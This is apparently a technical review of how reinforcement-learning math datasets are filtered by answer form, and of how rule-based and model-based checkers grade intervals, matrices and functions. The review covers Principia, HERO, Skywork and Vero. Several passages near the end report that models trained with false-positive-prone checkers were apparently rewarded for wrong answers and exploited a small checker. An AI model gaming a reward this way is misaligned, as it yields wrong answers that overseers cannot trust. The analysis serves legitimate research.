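| (1 + √5)/2 | `\frac{1+\sqrt{5}}{2}` | 20 | Kept |
| (−1 + √5)/2 | `\frac{-1+\sqrt{5}}{2}` | 21 | Removed |
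| All x below −3 or above 3 | `(-\infty,-3)\cup(3,\infty)` | 26 | Removed |
| π/4 + nπ/2 | `\frac{\pi}{4}+\frac{n\pi}{2}` | 28 | Removed |

The two fractions are equally easy to check, but the rule excludes one of them because its minus sign makes it too long. The answer "does not exist" has 14 characters and would pass, although it is the kind of answer the rule is meant to exclude. The family f(x) = cx also passes, although it is among the hardest answers to compare.

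The length limit excludes nearly all answers in some forms. The usual LaTeX commands that open and close a matrix in round brackets take up 28 characters before any entries are added, so every matrix written that way exceeds the limit. Unions of intervals are often too long as well, since each infinity symbol takes six characters. The union (−∞, −3) ∪ (3, ∞), for example, would pass if the reference answer were written as |x| > 3.

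The stated reason hardly applies to these forms. Math-Verify, which Li and colleagues used as the basis for their checker, compares unions of intervals as sets and matrices entry by entry. They also improved it by adding several stages of comparison and repairs for units, π, degrees, percentages and small differences in precision, though the repairs they list mainly help with numbers. A rule that removed long answers only if they contained ordinary words would have removed the sentences and kept the matrices.

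The answer-length limit was one of four filters that together removed 94% of the candidates, so that figure is weak evidence of how many problems the limit itself removed. The figure also understates how much the surviving problems have been filtered. Of the roughly one million candidates, 105,000 came from Skywork-OR1, 50,000 from Big-Math and 17,000 from DAPO's integer-answer set, and the builders of each dataset had already applied their own rules. AceReason-Nemotron likewise starts partly from DeepScaleR. If one of these parent datasets lacks a problem whose answer is an interval, later projects can't recover that problem from it.

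### Using models to find bad reference answers

NuminaMath's problems come largely from websites and scanned documents, and converting them to text introduced many errors. Hundreds of thousands of reference answers are too many to check by hand, so dataset builders run a strong model on each problem and check whether its answer agrees with the reference.

Chen and colleagues gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 up to eight attempts at each problem. They kept a problem only if a rule-based checker built on SymPy accepted the majority answer. When they looked at problems that the model consistently failed, they often found ambiguous wording or scanning errors, so they discarded all such problems.

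A problem also looks faulty if the checker rejects every correct answer to it. If the stored answer is (2, ∞) and all eight attempts end in x > 2, the filter can remove a sound problem along with those that contain scanning errors. With voting, the program must also decide which of the eight answers are the same before it can find a majority. If it counts x > 2, (2, ∞) and x ∈ (2, ∞) as three different answers, the correct answer may lose to a wrong one.

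Chen and colleagues say they excluded programming problems with several valid solutions because they wanted to avoid false negatives. They don't give their reason for excluding mathematics problems with complex answers, but it may well be the same.

*Magistral* describes a two-stage filter based on difficulty. Mistral sampled 16 solutions to each problem from an existing model, Mistral Large 2, and removed problems that the model never solved or solved too often. It trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the rest, then used the new model to grade the entire original dataset again. Mistral reasoned that the first, weaker model would have labelled many hard but valid problems unsolvable.

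That is a sensible precaution against a weak model, but a stronger model doesn't help if the checker rejects every correct answer. Mistral's last step could make matters worse. It removed problems for which most of the 16 solutions agreed with one another but not with the reference answer, on the grounds that the reference was probably wrong. Such agreement is good evidence of a wrong reference if the checker can be trusted with that form of answer. If it can't, a problem is more likely to be removed when the model solves it reliably. Difficulty filtering as a whole cut the dataset from 501,000 problems to 38,000, but most of the removed problems may simply have been too easy or too hard.

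Big-Math has a more lenient rule, which keeps a problem if at least one model-generated solution matches its answer. Albalak and colleagues generated 64 solutions per problem with a small Llama model and, for some problems, five to eight with a much larger one. They did not apply the rule to four sources that came with ready-made answers, including MATH and Omni-MATH. They used a similar test on the multiple-choice questions they had rewritten, which reduced 88,983 candidates to 48,698, partly by removing those that the small model always solved. They write that when neither model matched the new answer, it is hard to tell whether the model or the answer was wrong, but the checker could also have been wrong.

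### An illustration with 16 attempts

A small calculation shows why the kind of checker error matters so much here. Suppose that a builder samples 16 responses to each problem and keeps the problem if the checker accepts at least two, as Shang and colleagues did for their integer dataset. Suppose also that the model's true success rate is 0.3 on every problem and that the checker never accepts a wrong answer. If it accepts each correct answer with probability a, independently of the others, then any one response passes with probability p = 0.3a, and the chance of keeping the problem is

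$$1-(1-p)^{16}-16\,p\,(1-p)^{15}.$$

The checker in the last row of the table has a different pattern of errors. It grades 40% of the problems perfectly and rejects every answer to the other 60%.

| Checker | Share of correct answers accepted | Share of problems kept |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 97% |
| Random errors | 90% | 96% |
| Random errors | 40% | 59% |
| Fails on 60% of problems | 40% | 39% |

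A checker that randomly rejects one correct answer in ten removes almost no good problems, because each problem has many chances to pass. The checkers in the last two rows have the same recall, but the one whose errors depend on the problem removes far more good problems.

With 64 attempts per problem and the same threshold of two, the share of problems kept would rise to 99.7% in the third row. In the last row it would rise only to 40%, because more attempts don't help when the checker rejects every correct answer to a problem.

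Random errors leave the mix of answer forms in the dataset unchanged, while the other checker removes the forms it can't handle. Its recall on the filtered data would then be 100%, even though it was 40% on the original data. This is a reason to be careful with the high recall that Huang and colleagues measured on sets such as DeepScaleR and Skywork-OR1.

Real checkers fall somewhere between these extremes. Xin found a correlation of 0.53 between errors on the same problem, which suggests that the errors are far from random.

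### How the Skywork team chose a checker

Before any model attempted the problems, the Skywork team used the checker Math-Verify to extract the answer from each written solution again, and kept only problems where the result matched the stored answer. This catches wrong stored answers, but it also removes problems whose answers Math-Verify can't parse. The Skywork report gives no count for either.

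The team considered five checkers for the training reward: verl's version of the original MATH grader, Prime Verifier, the Qwen2.5 grader, DeepScaleR's checker and Math-Verify. After examining a small sample by hand, it ruled out the Qwen2.5 grader, which lost information in parsing, such as the exponent in a², and Prime Verifier, which sometimes stopped responding. It then ran the other three on saved responses to NuminaMath problems and compared how many responses per problem each accepted. Based on these counts and human judgement, it preferred Math-Verify to the MATH grader, as mentioned earlier, and to DeepScaleR's checker for the same reasons.

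*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* gives no error rates for this comparison, and the test may have favoured Math-Verify, the winner. It used responses saved when the team estimated problem difficulty, a step the report describes after the Math-Verify filter. If the steps ran in that order, the filter had already removed the problems Math-Verify was most likely to mishandle.

The team also found that parsing a bare reference answer could change the expression, so it put each reference answer in a box before running the comparison.

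After 16 attempts at each mathematics problem and eight at each programming problem, the team dropped the problems with no accepted response and those with nothing but accepted responses:

| Problems | Model | Never accepted | Always accepted | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7B | 21.4% | 32.4% | 46.2% |
| Mathematics | 32B | 20.7% | 42.0% | 37.3% |
| Programming | 7B | 28% | 24% | 48% |
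| Programming | 32B | 17.1% | 45.4% | 37.6% |

The larger model always solved 42.0% of the mathematics problems, nearly ten points more than the smaller one, but the share never solved was almost the same for both models. In programming, where the checker runs test cases instead of comparing answers, that share fell from 28% with the smaller model to 17.1% with the larger.

The larger model didn't solve many of the mathematics problems in the "never accepted" column, as it should have if they were merely hard. This suggests that many of them are impossible for any model to pass, because the reference answer is wrong, the question is incomplete or the checker can't match the answer. The column represents about 22,000 problems for the larger model. Having a person or a strong language model regrade a few hundred of them would take little work, and it would show how many belong to each group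 and what is lost by using this kind of filter.

Agreement with a model doesn't guarantee that a problem is sound either. When people reviewed a few hundred of the remaining problems, they found questions such as "Which number is greater than 0.7", which was missing its list of options. A model had still matched the stored answer at least once in 16 attempts. The team then had two language models vote on the quality of every problem, which removed another 1,000 to 2,000.

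### Measuring the effect of an answer filter

Vero is unusual because its builders tested whether their answer filter improved training. A language model first rewrites each reference answer in a standard form, stripping units and turning numbers into decimals. The pipeline then drops answers that have several values, are symbolic expressions that can't be reduced (presumably to a single number), or use notation the checker doesn't support.

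Sarch and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on filtered and unfiltered data. Filtering changed the average benchmark score from 45.4 to 45.5 in science and mathematics, where answers are typically numeric or symbolic, and from 60.0 to 59.9 for charts and documents. The only clear gain was in recognising objects and recalling facts about them, from 62.5 to 64.6. Descriptions in ordinary words are common in that category, and the filter removes the ambiguous ones.

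The filter appears to have produced no measurable improvement in mathematics. It may have done no harm either, but harm would be hard to detect on the benchmarks if their own answers are mostly single values. Sarch and colleagues kept the filter for every category it could apply to, since the largest gain outweighed the small losses.

Vero didn't apply the mathematics filter to questions that require a model to locate objects in an image. In one of these, the model has to find the surveillance cameras, and the answer is a list of rectangles, each given by four coordinates. That answer is more complicated than the pair of roots −2 and 6, which the filter would drop for having two values. The difference is that the datasets for locating objects already use a standard format, and Vero has separate reward functions for different kinds of task. A list of roots could be handled in the same way,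 with a prescribed format and a short function that ignores order.

### The same filters in data for model-based checkers

A builder who used a language model as the checker could relax many of these rules. But people who train and test such checkers often filter their labelled examples in a similar way.

*Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) trains a model to judge pairs of solutions. To get reliable labels, it excludes proofs, multi-part questions, ambiguous questions and problems whose final answer is not a single numeric expression. The remaining mathematics data has 3,634 examples from 628 questions. A model trained on this data is not trained to judge intervals or functions, the answers on which rule-based checkers are least reliable.

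*PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for checkers that is unrelated to Prime Verifier, draws on more than seven million problems, mainly from university textbooks and examinations, so it should have a wider range of answer forms than competition problems do. It filters out questions without a unique reference answer, but which questions this removes depends on how strictly one reads "unique". An interval is a unique answer that people write in several ways, whereas an antiderivative isn't unique, as the earlier example of sin²x and −cos²x showed.

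## Principia, a training set made of the excluded answer forms

Dataset builders who filter problems by answer form rarely find out what the removed problems would have taught a model. The Principia project, released in March 2026 by researchers at Meta, UCLA and Carnegie Mellon University, makes it possible to estimate this. Its training set, the Principia Collection, has 248,748 problems whose answers are all equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. The project summary, Meta's *Principia*, argues that a model needs practice deriving such objects to help with real scientific work.

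Existing collections had too few suitable problems, so Aggarwal and colleagues generated new ones with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They started from 9,573 topics in two subject classifications, one for mathematics and one for physics. For each topic, the model described 40 techniques that an expert might use, then wrote a problem for each of the 382,920 descriptions. Each answer had to take one of the six forms, chosen at random. The model then revised the problems to make them harder. For example, the answer to one draft about statistical mechanics was the inequality F′ ≤ F between two free energies, and the answer to the revised version was a lower and an upper bound on F − F′.

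GPT-OSS-120B also screened the results, rejecting problems that contained several questions, didn't call for the intended answer form, or gave away the answer. Together, this screening and the vote that supplied the reference answers removed 134,172 problems, or 35%. The paper doesn't give separate counts for the two steps.

### Choosing a reference answer by vote

The generated problems came without answers, so GPT-OSS-120B attempted each one eight times, and the majority answer became the reference. As in the voting by Chen and colleagues, finding the majority requires first deciding which answers are equivalent.

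Aggarwal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B compare every pair of differently written answers. Its judgments can contradict one another, for example by matching A with B and B with C but not A with C. For each matched pair, a program therefore checks how often the model gave both answers the same verdict when comparing them with each of the others, and cancels the match if the rate is below 60%. It then joins the remaining matches into groups and accepts a group that has at least five of the eight votes.

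Suppose that eight attempts at a problem produce these five strings:

| Answer | Attempts |
|---|---|
| (2, ∞) | 3 |
| x > 2 | 2 |
| x ∈ (2, ∞) | 1 |
| [2, ∞) | 1 |
| x ≥ 2 | 1 |

The model correctly matches the top three forms with one another and the bottom two with each other, but it also matches x ∈ (2, ∞) with [2, ∞). This mistake would join all eight answers into a single group. The program checks the match by comparing how the two forms match the other three. Of these, x ∈ (2, ∞) matches (2, ∞) and x > 2, while [2, ∞) matches only x ≥ 2. The two forms disagree in all three comparisons, so the program cancels their match. It keeps the correct matches, which agree in at least two of three comparisons. The open interval wins with six votes.

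The repair can cancel matches but not add them, so it can also do harm. For example, all eight attempts may be correct but use three notations, with four, two and two votes, and the model may fail to match the most common notation with one of the others. With only three notations, each pair has just one comparison to rely on, so a single mistake in that comparison makes the agreement zero. Depending on which pair the program examines first, it can then produce two groups of four votes and discard the problem.

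The answer form still affects which problems the procedure keeps. Aggarwal and colleagues also used it to make about 300,000 problems with numerical answers and 350,000 multiple-choice problems. If those sets each started from 382,920 drafts too, the procedure kept 78% of the numerical drafts and 91% of the multiple-choice drafts, compared with 65% of the drafts with complex answer forms.

Like the integer filter of Shang and colleagues, the vote removes hard problems. If GPT-OSS-120B solves a problem half the time and its wrong answers all differ, the chance of five matching votes is only 36%.

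A model can repeat a mistake, so five matching votes don't prove that an answer is right. Meta says the procedure is effective in ensuring correctness, but neither the summary nor the paper gives an error rate for the reference answers.

Some questions also allow more than one correct answer. One interval problem in the paper asks for "a rigorous interval" that is guaranteed to contain the energy of a chain of 100 quantum spins. The reference answer is [−44.31471806, −44.28]. A model answered [−44.31471806, −44.19471806]. This interval is wider but, on the information given, is also guaranteed to contain the energy. A checker that tests for equivalence has to reject it, although the question does not ask for the smallest interval.

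### A benchmark with the answer options removed

To test models on the same six forms, Aggarwal and colleagues built PrincipiaBench from four existing collections: RealMath (research-level mathematics), Physics, ARB, and the mathematics and engineering parts of SuperGPQA. The reference answers come from those collections, not from GPT-OSS-120B. SuperGPQA is a multiple-choice test, so they deleted the answer options.

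A model and then human reviewers removed problems that had other kinds of answers, had several parts or lacked information, which left 2,286. Aggarwal and colleagues later dropped another 128 because the verdicts on them varied substantially, so even a benchmark designed for hard-to-check answers excludes some problems because they are hard to check. The final benchmark has 2,158 problems, although the paper also gives the total as 2,558.

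PrincipiaBench uses o3, a 2025 OpenAI reasoning model, as its judge. When the answer options were removed from the SuperGPQA questions, o3's own score fell from 69.1% to 57.2%, and that of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B fell from 69.3% to 53.7%. The paper's text reports smaller falls, to 62.9% and 55.6%, but those are averages over all four parts of PrincipiaBench. Some decline is expected, because a model can no longer guess or work backwards from the options.

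Deleting the options can also leave an unsatisfactory question. In an example from the paper, f assigns a 2 × 2 matrix to each element of a finite group (a two-dimensional representation), and 1 is an eigenvalue of every matrix. The problem is to find the average of the matrices' traces. The reference answer is this average written as a sum, which is valid for any two-dimensional representation and does not use the eigenvalue condition. With that condition, the average is 2 if every matrix is the identity and 1 otherwise. The sum may have been the best of the ten options, but in an open question, a checker could reject the more informative answer because it looks different.

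### Where Math-Verify and o3 disagree

Aggarwal and colleagues also tested the checkers. They collected answers to PrincipiaBench from two GPT-OSS models and had both Math-Verify and o3 compare them with the reference answers. They then drew 100 answers that only Math-Verify accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted. Two people judged whether each answer was equivalent to its reference answer. Principia VerifyBench consists of the 168 pairs on which both people gave the same definite verdict.

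Math-Verify agreed with the human verdict on 10 of these 168 pairs (5.95%). The sample contains only cases in which the two checkers disagreed, so this figure isn't Math-Verify's accuracy on all complex answers. That accuracy depends on how often the checkers disagree, which the paper doesn't report. Assuming they are right whenever they agree, Math-Verify would be right about 91% of the time if they disagreed on 10% of all answers, and about 53% of the time if they disagreed on half.

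The 94.05% agreement reported for o3 follows from the other checker's percentage. Exactly one of the two checkers is right on each pair in the sample, so their percentages must add up to 100. These figures support choosing o3 when the checkers disagree, but they don't measure how often both make the same mistake.

The published precision of 5.38% and recall of 6.67% are enough to reconstruct Math-Verify's verdicts:

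| Human verdict | Math-Verify accepts | Math-Verify rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Not equivalent | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| Total | 93 | 75 | 168 |

Only 5 of the 93 pairs that Math-Verify accepted were equivalent. The other 88 were false positives, which Huang and colleagues had rarely found on short answers. Because the pairs were sampled equally in both directions, they can't be used to estimate how common false positives are on complex forms, but two models' answers to about 2,200 problems were enough to supply 100 candidates.

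The examples printed in the paper are all wrongful rejections, so the cause of the false positives is unclear. Partial parsing is one possible cause, since a parser that reads only the first line of a piecewise function will match any two functions that share that line. Tao and colleagues found far fewer false positives on HardVerify-Math. Their published rates imply that Math-Verify, called directly, accepted about 155 of the 750 responses, about 6 of them wrongly. The version in verl accepted no wrong answers.

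People also found the pairs that only o3 accepted harder to judge. Of these 100 pairs, 25 did not get two matching verdicts, compared with 7 of the 100 that only Math-Verify accepted. Human reviewers may therefore be unsure about equivalences that a language model recognises but the rules miss.

Other language models did about as well as o3. Qwen3-4B agreed with people on 92.3% of the pairs and GPT-OSS-120B on 95.2%, two pairs more than o3. The small trained checker general-verifier agreed on only 82.7%, mainly because of low precision. Its recall was 93.2%, although Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the weakness of trained checkers mainly to low recall. The published rates imply that general-verifier and GPT-OSS-120B each accepted 69 equivalent pairs, but general-verifier also accepted 14 pairs that weren't equivalent, compared with 2 for GPT-OSS-120B.

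### Two training sets and three checkers

Aggarwal and colleagues then used these checkers to train Qwen3-4B-Base on either DeepScaleR or the Principia Collection, with 32 rollouts per problem. The overall score in the table is the plain average of eight results: the four parts of PrincipiaBench, two multiple-choice tests, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

| Training data | Checker | PrincipiaBench | AIME 2024 | Overall |
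|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.31 | 12.50 | 13.31 |
| DeepScaleR | Math-Verify | 24.14 | 23.02 | 28.67 |
| DeepScaleR | general-verifier | 25.81 | 25.00 | 29.93 |
| DeepScaleR | GPT-OSS-120B | 26.42 | 24.17 | 30.45 |
| Principia | Math-Verify | 14.89 | 5.52 | 16.30 |
| Principia | general-verifier | 8.34 | 0.42 | 9.54 |
| Principia | GPT-OSS-120B | 29.66 | 22.71 | 31.80 |

(For DeepScaleR with GPT-OSS-120B, the paper prints a PrincipiaBench average of 27.42, but its four parts average 26.42.)

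The choice of checker changed the overall score by less than 2 points when training on DeepScaleR and by 22 points when training on Principia. A builder who had only Math-Verify would have been right to exclude the complex forms, because with that checker, training on DeepScaleR gave a score 12.4 points higher than training on Principia. With GPT-OSS-120B as the checker, training on Principia gave the higher score, by 1.4 points overall and 3.2 points on PrincipiaBench.

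Training on Principia with Math-Verify also lowered the AIME 2024 score to less than half of the untrained model's. Missing rewards would normally only slow or stop learning, so this drop suggests that the model was rewarded for wrong answers, which would be consistent with the false positives in the checker test. The paper doesn't include an analysis of the rewards that could confirm this.

The low score with general-verifier is surprising because Huang and colleagues had used it without trouble, though only to review answers that Math-Verify had rejected, and most of the answers in their experiments were short. It also worked well here on DeepScaleR. Its failure on Principia is consistent with the 14 false positives and resembles the exploitation that Huang and colleagues saw with another small checker, but Aggarwal and colleagues attribute it only to the checker's imperfections. Whatever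 the cause, a checker that is safe for some answer forms may not be safe for others.

### The same topics with different kinds of answers

DeepScaleR and Principia differ in more than answer form. DeepScaleR consists of competition problems, mostly written by people, while Principia consists of graduate-level problems written by a model. To isolate the effect of answer form, Aggarwal and colleagues trained the same base model on the numerical and multiple-choice problems they had generated from the same topics. The numerical answers are integers, fractions and decimals, with or without units.

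They also combined the sets in two ways. For joint training, they trained one model on a mixture of problems from the sets. For weight merging, they trained a separate model on each set and averaged the models' parameters.

| Training answers | PrincipiaBench | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.31 | 18.09 | 12.50 | 10.21 | 13.31 |
| Mathematical objects | 29.66 | 43.56 | 22.71 | 23.96 | 31.80 |
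| Numbers | 27.34 | 43.50 | 26.98 | 23.75 | 31.19 |
| Multiple choice | 24.96 | 29.29 | 17.71 | 19.79 | 25.15 |
| Objects and numbers, joint training | 27.62 | 42.27 | 22.50 | 20.31 | 29.92 |
| Objects and numbers, merged | 30.72 | 44.79 | 25.94 | 24.92 | 33.23 |

(The paper prints 29.97 for the merged model's PrincipiaBench average, but its four parts average 30.72.)

Training on objects gave a PrincipiaBench score 2.3 points higher than training on numbers, and scores were 1.3 to 3.6 points higher on each of the four parts. Training on numbers gave a score 4.3 points higher on AIME 2024, but that exam has only 30 problems, so the difference is about 1.3 problems per attempt. The two were level on AIME 2025.

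The small overall lead for objects depends on how the scores are weighted. Four of the eight scores come from PrincipiaBench, so complex answers count for half of the average. If PrincipiaBench, the multiple-choice tests and the AIME exams each count for a third, both models score 32.5.

Training on numerical answers alone raised the model's PrincipiaBench score by 16.0 points, compared with 18.3 points for training on mathematical objects. Excluding complex forms therefore reduced the gain by about 2 points on problems that need them. Most of what a model learns from numerical problems seems to carry over to intervals and matrices.

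Part of this shared gain may have little to do with mathematics. The untrained model scored 18% on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four options, so it must often have failed to give a readable answer. Training on any of the sets could fix that, much as Chaudhry's control run improved accuracy by rewarding the model just for stating a final answer.

The 2-point difference also leaves out any harm from losing topics, because Aggarwal and colleagues kept the topics fixed and changed the form of the answer. When a builder deletes every problem whose answer is an interval or a family of functions, the dataset can lose much of its material on inequalities or functional equations. To measure the effect of that loss, one would have to train on an ordinary collection before and after filtering it by answer form, using a checker that can grade every answer.

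Adding the missing forms to a numerical dataset didn't help much. Joint training scored only 0.3 points higher on PrincipiaBench than training on numbers alone, and 1.3 points lower overall. Merging did much better, but it combines two full training runs and so used more computation. Averaging two models trained on the same kind of answer might also have raised the score. The paper reports no such control, so the variety of answer forms may not explain all of merging's advantage.

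Adding multiple-choice problems made both methods worse. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that a model trained on such problems learns to reason backwards from the options, which doesn't help with questions that have no options.

### How much depends on GPT-OSS-120B

GPT-OSS-120B generated the Principia problems, screened them, supplied the reference answers and graded the rollouts to determine which earned a reward. A model trained this way learns to match GPT-OSS-120B's answers, whether or not they are correct. On PrincipiaBench, where the reference answers come from other sources, GPT-OSS-120B scored 58.1%. Voting should make its reference answers more accurate than its single attempts, but a mistake it makes consistently will pass the vote.

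The benchmarks help distinguish this agreement from progress. o3 judged the answers to PrincipiaBench, so the trained model couldn't have gained there just by exploiting quirks of GPT-OSS-120B's grading. Scores also rose on AIME and GPQA-Diamond, whose answers are simple enough to check without a language model. The reference answers must therefore be right often enough to be useful.

The comparison between objects and numbers is also fairly sound, because the same model produced both datasets. But if GPT-OSS-120B makes more mistakes on matrices than on integers, the object data will have more wrong reference answers. Training on objects might then have worked better with correct answers, and the 2-point difference would understate its value.

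### Training on answers that rules reject

Tao and colleagues had tried a different approach in October 2025. Their Hybrid Reinforcement method, HERO, keeps the rule-based checker and adds a reward model, a neural network that scores each response. Unlike the language model in a hybrid checker, the reward model doesn't compare the answer with a reference. They published the work at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

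A reward model isn't accurate enough to replace the checker. At the most lenient threshold that Tao and colleagues tried on HardVerify-Math, theirs accepted 91.7% of correct responses but also 46.4% of wrong ones. HERO therefore uses its scores only to rank responses that received the same verdict from the rules. Let z be a response's score, rescaled so that the lowest in its category (accepted or rejected) is 0 and the highest is 1. Its reward is

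$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha z & \text{if the rules reject it,} \\ 1-\beta+2\beta z & \text{if the rules accept it,} \end{cases}$$

where α and β are 0.1 for data that is hard to check. Rejected responses then earn between −0.1 and 0.1 and accepted ones between 0.9 and 1.1.

Unlike ordinary GRPO, HERO still provides a training signal when the rules reject every rollout. If the reward model scores four rejected rollouts 6, 4, 2 and 0, their rewards are 0.1, 0.03, −0.03 and −0.1. GRPO then divides these by their standard deviation, giving advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The small α therefore limits the reward model's influence in groups with mixed verdicts, but not in groups where every rollout is rejected. On a problem whose answer the rules can't parse, the training signal comes entirely from the reward model.

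HERO also multiplies the rewards by a weight that is larger for problems where the reward model's scores vary more. This weight is the same for every rollout in the group, so the same division would cancel it. Tao and colleagues call the step "advantage reweighting", so they may apply the weight after the division.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the easy, hard and mixed sets described earlier. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks with answers that are easy to check and two with answers that are hard to check. Before this training, the model averaged 48.2 on the first four and 47.1 on the other two.

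| Training problems | Source of rewards | Easy-to-check tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Rules | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | Rules | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Rules | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
| | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

When the model trained on the hard-to-verify problems, it scored 9.4 points higher on the easy-to-check tests with HERO than with the rules, so HERO recovered much of the training value lost to the rules' rejections. But even with HERO, the model did best on both kinds of test when it trained on the easy set. This may again be because the hard set's problems are more difficult, rather than because of their answer form. OctoThinker-8B, a weaker base model, did slightly better with HERO when it trained on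 the hard set than on the easy one, scoring 34.6 against 32.6 on the hard-to-check tests.

Aggarwal and colleagues, several of them from the same team, later repeated the comparison with a much stronger judge. They sorted problems from the same source in a similar way, took 3,000 of each kind, and trained Qwen3-1.7B. The judge, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained to grade the smaller model's responses, could write out its reasoning before grading. The scores are averages over five mathematics competitions, and Qwen3-1.7B scored 35.20 before training.

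| Source of rewards | Easy to verify | Hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 39.63 | 35.67 |
| Trained judge with reference answers | 40.87 | 43.24 |
| Trained judge without reference answers | 41.18 | 43.41 |

The pattern matches the one in the Principia experiments. Training on the easily checked problems gave a score 4.0 points higher when rules checked the answers, but training on the problems that the rules couldn't check gave a score 2.2 to 2.4 points higher when the strong judge did. The competitions have easily checked answers, so the benefit wasn't limited to complex forms.

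The judge did just as well without the reference answers, which suggests that the smaller model was learning mainly from the judge's own mathematical ability. Aggarwal and colleagues also used a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the same size as the model it was grading. The score on the hard set was then 38.84, and training that judge to grade better lowered the score to 37.79. In the Principia experiments, too, the checker was far stronger than the model in training. A developer training its most capable model would have no stronger model to use as a judge.
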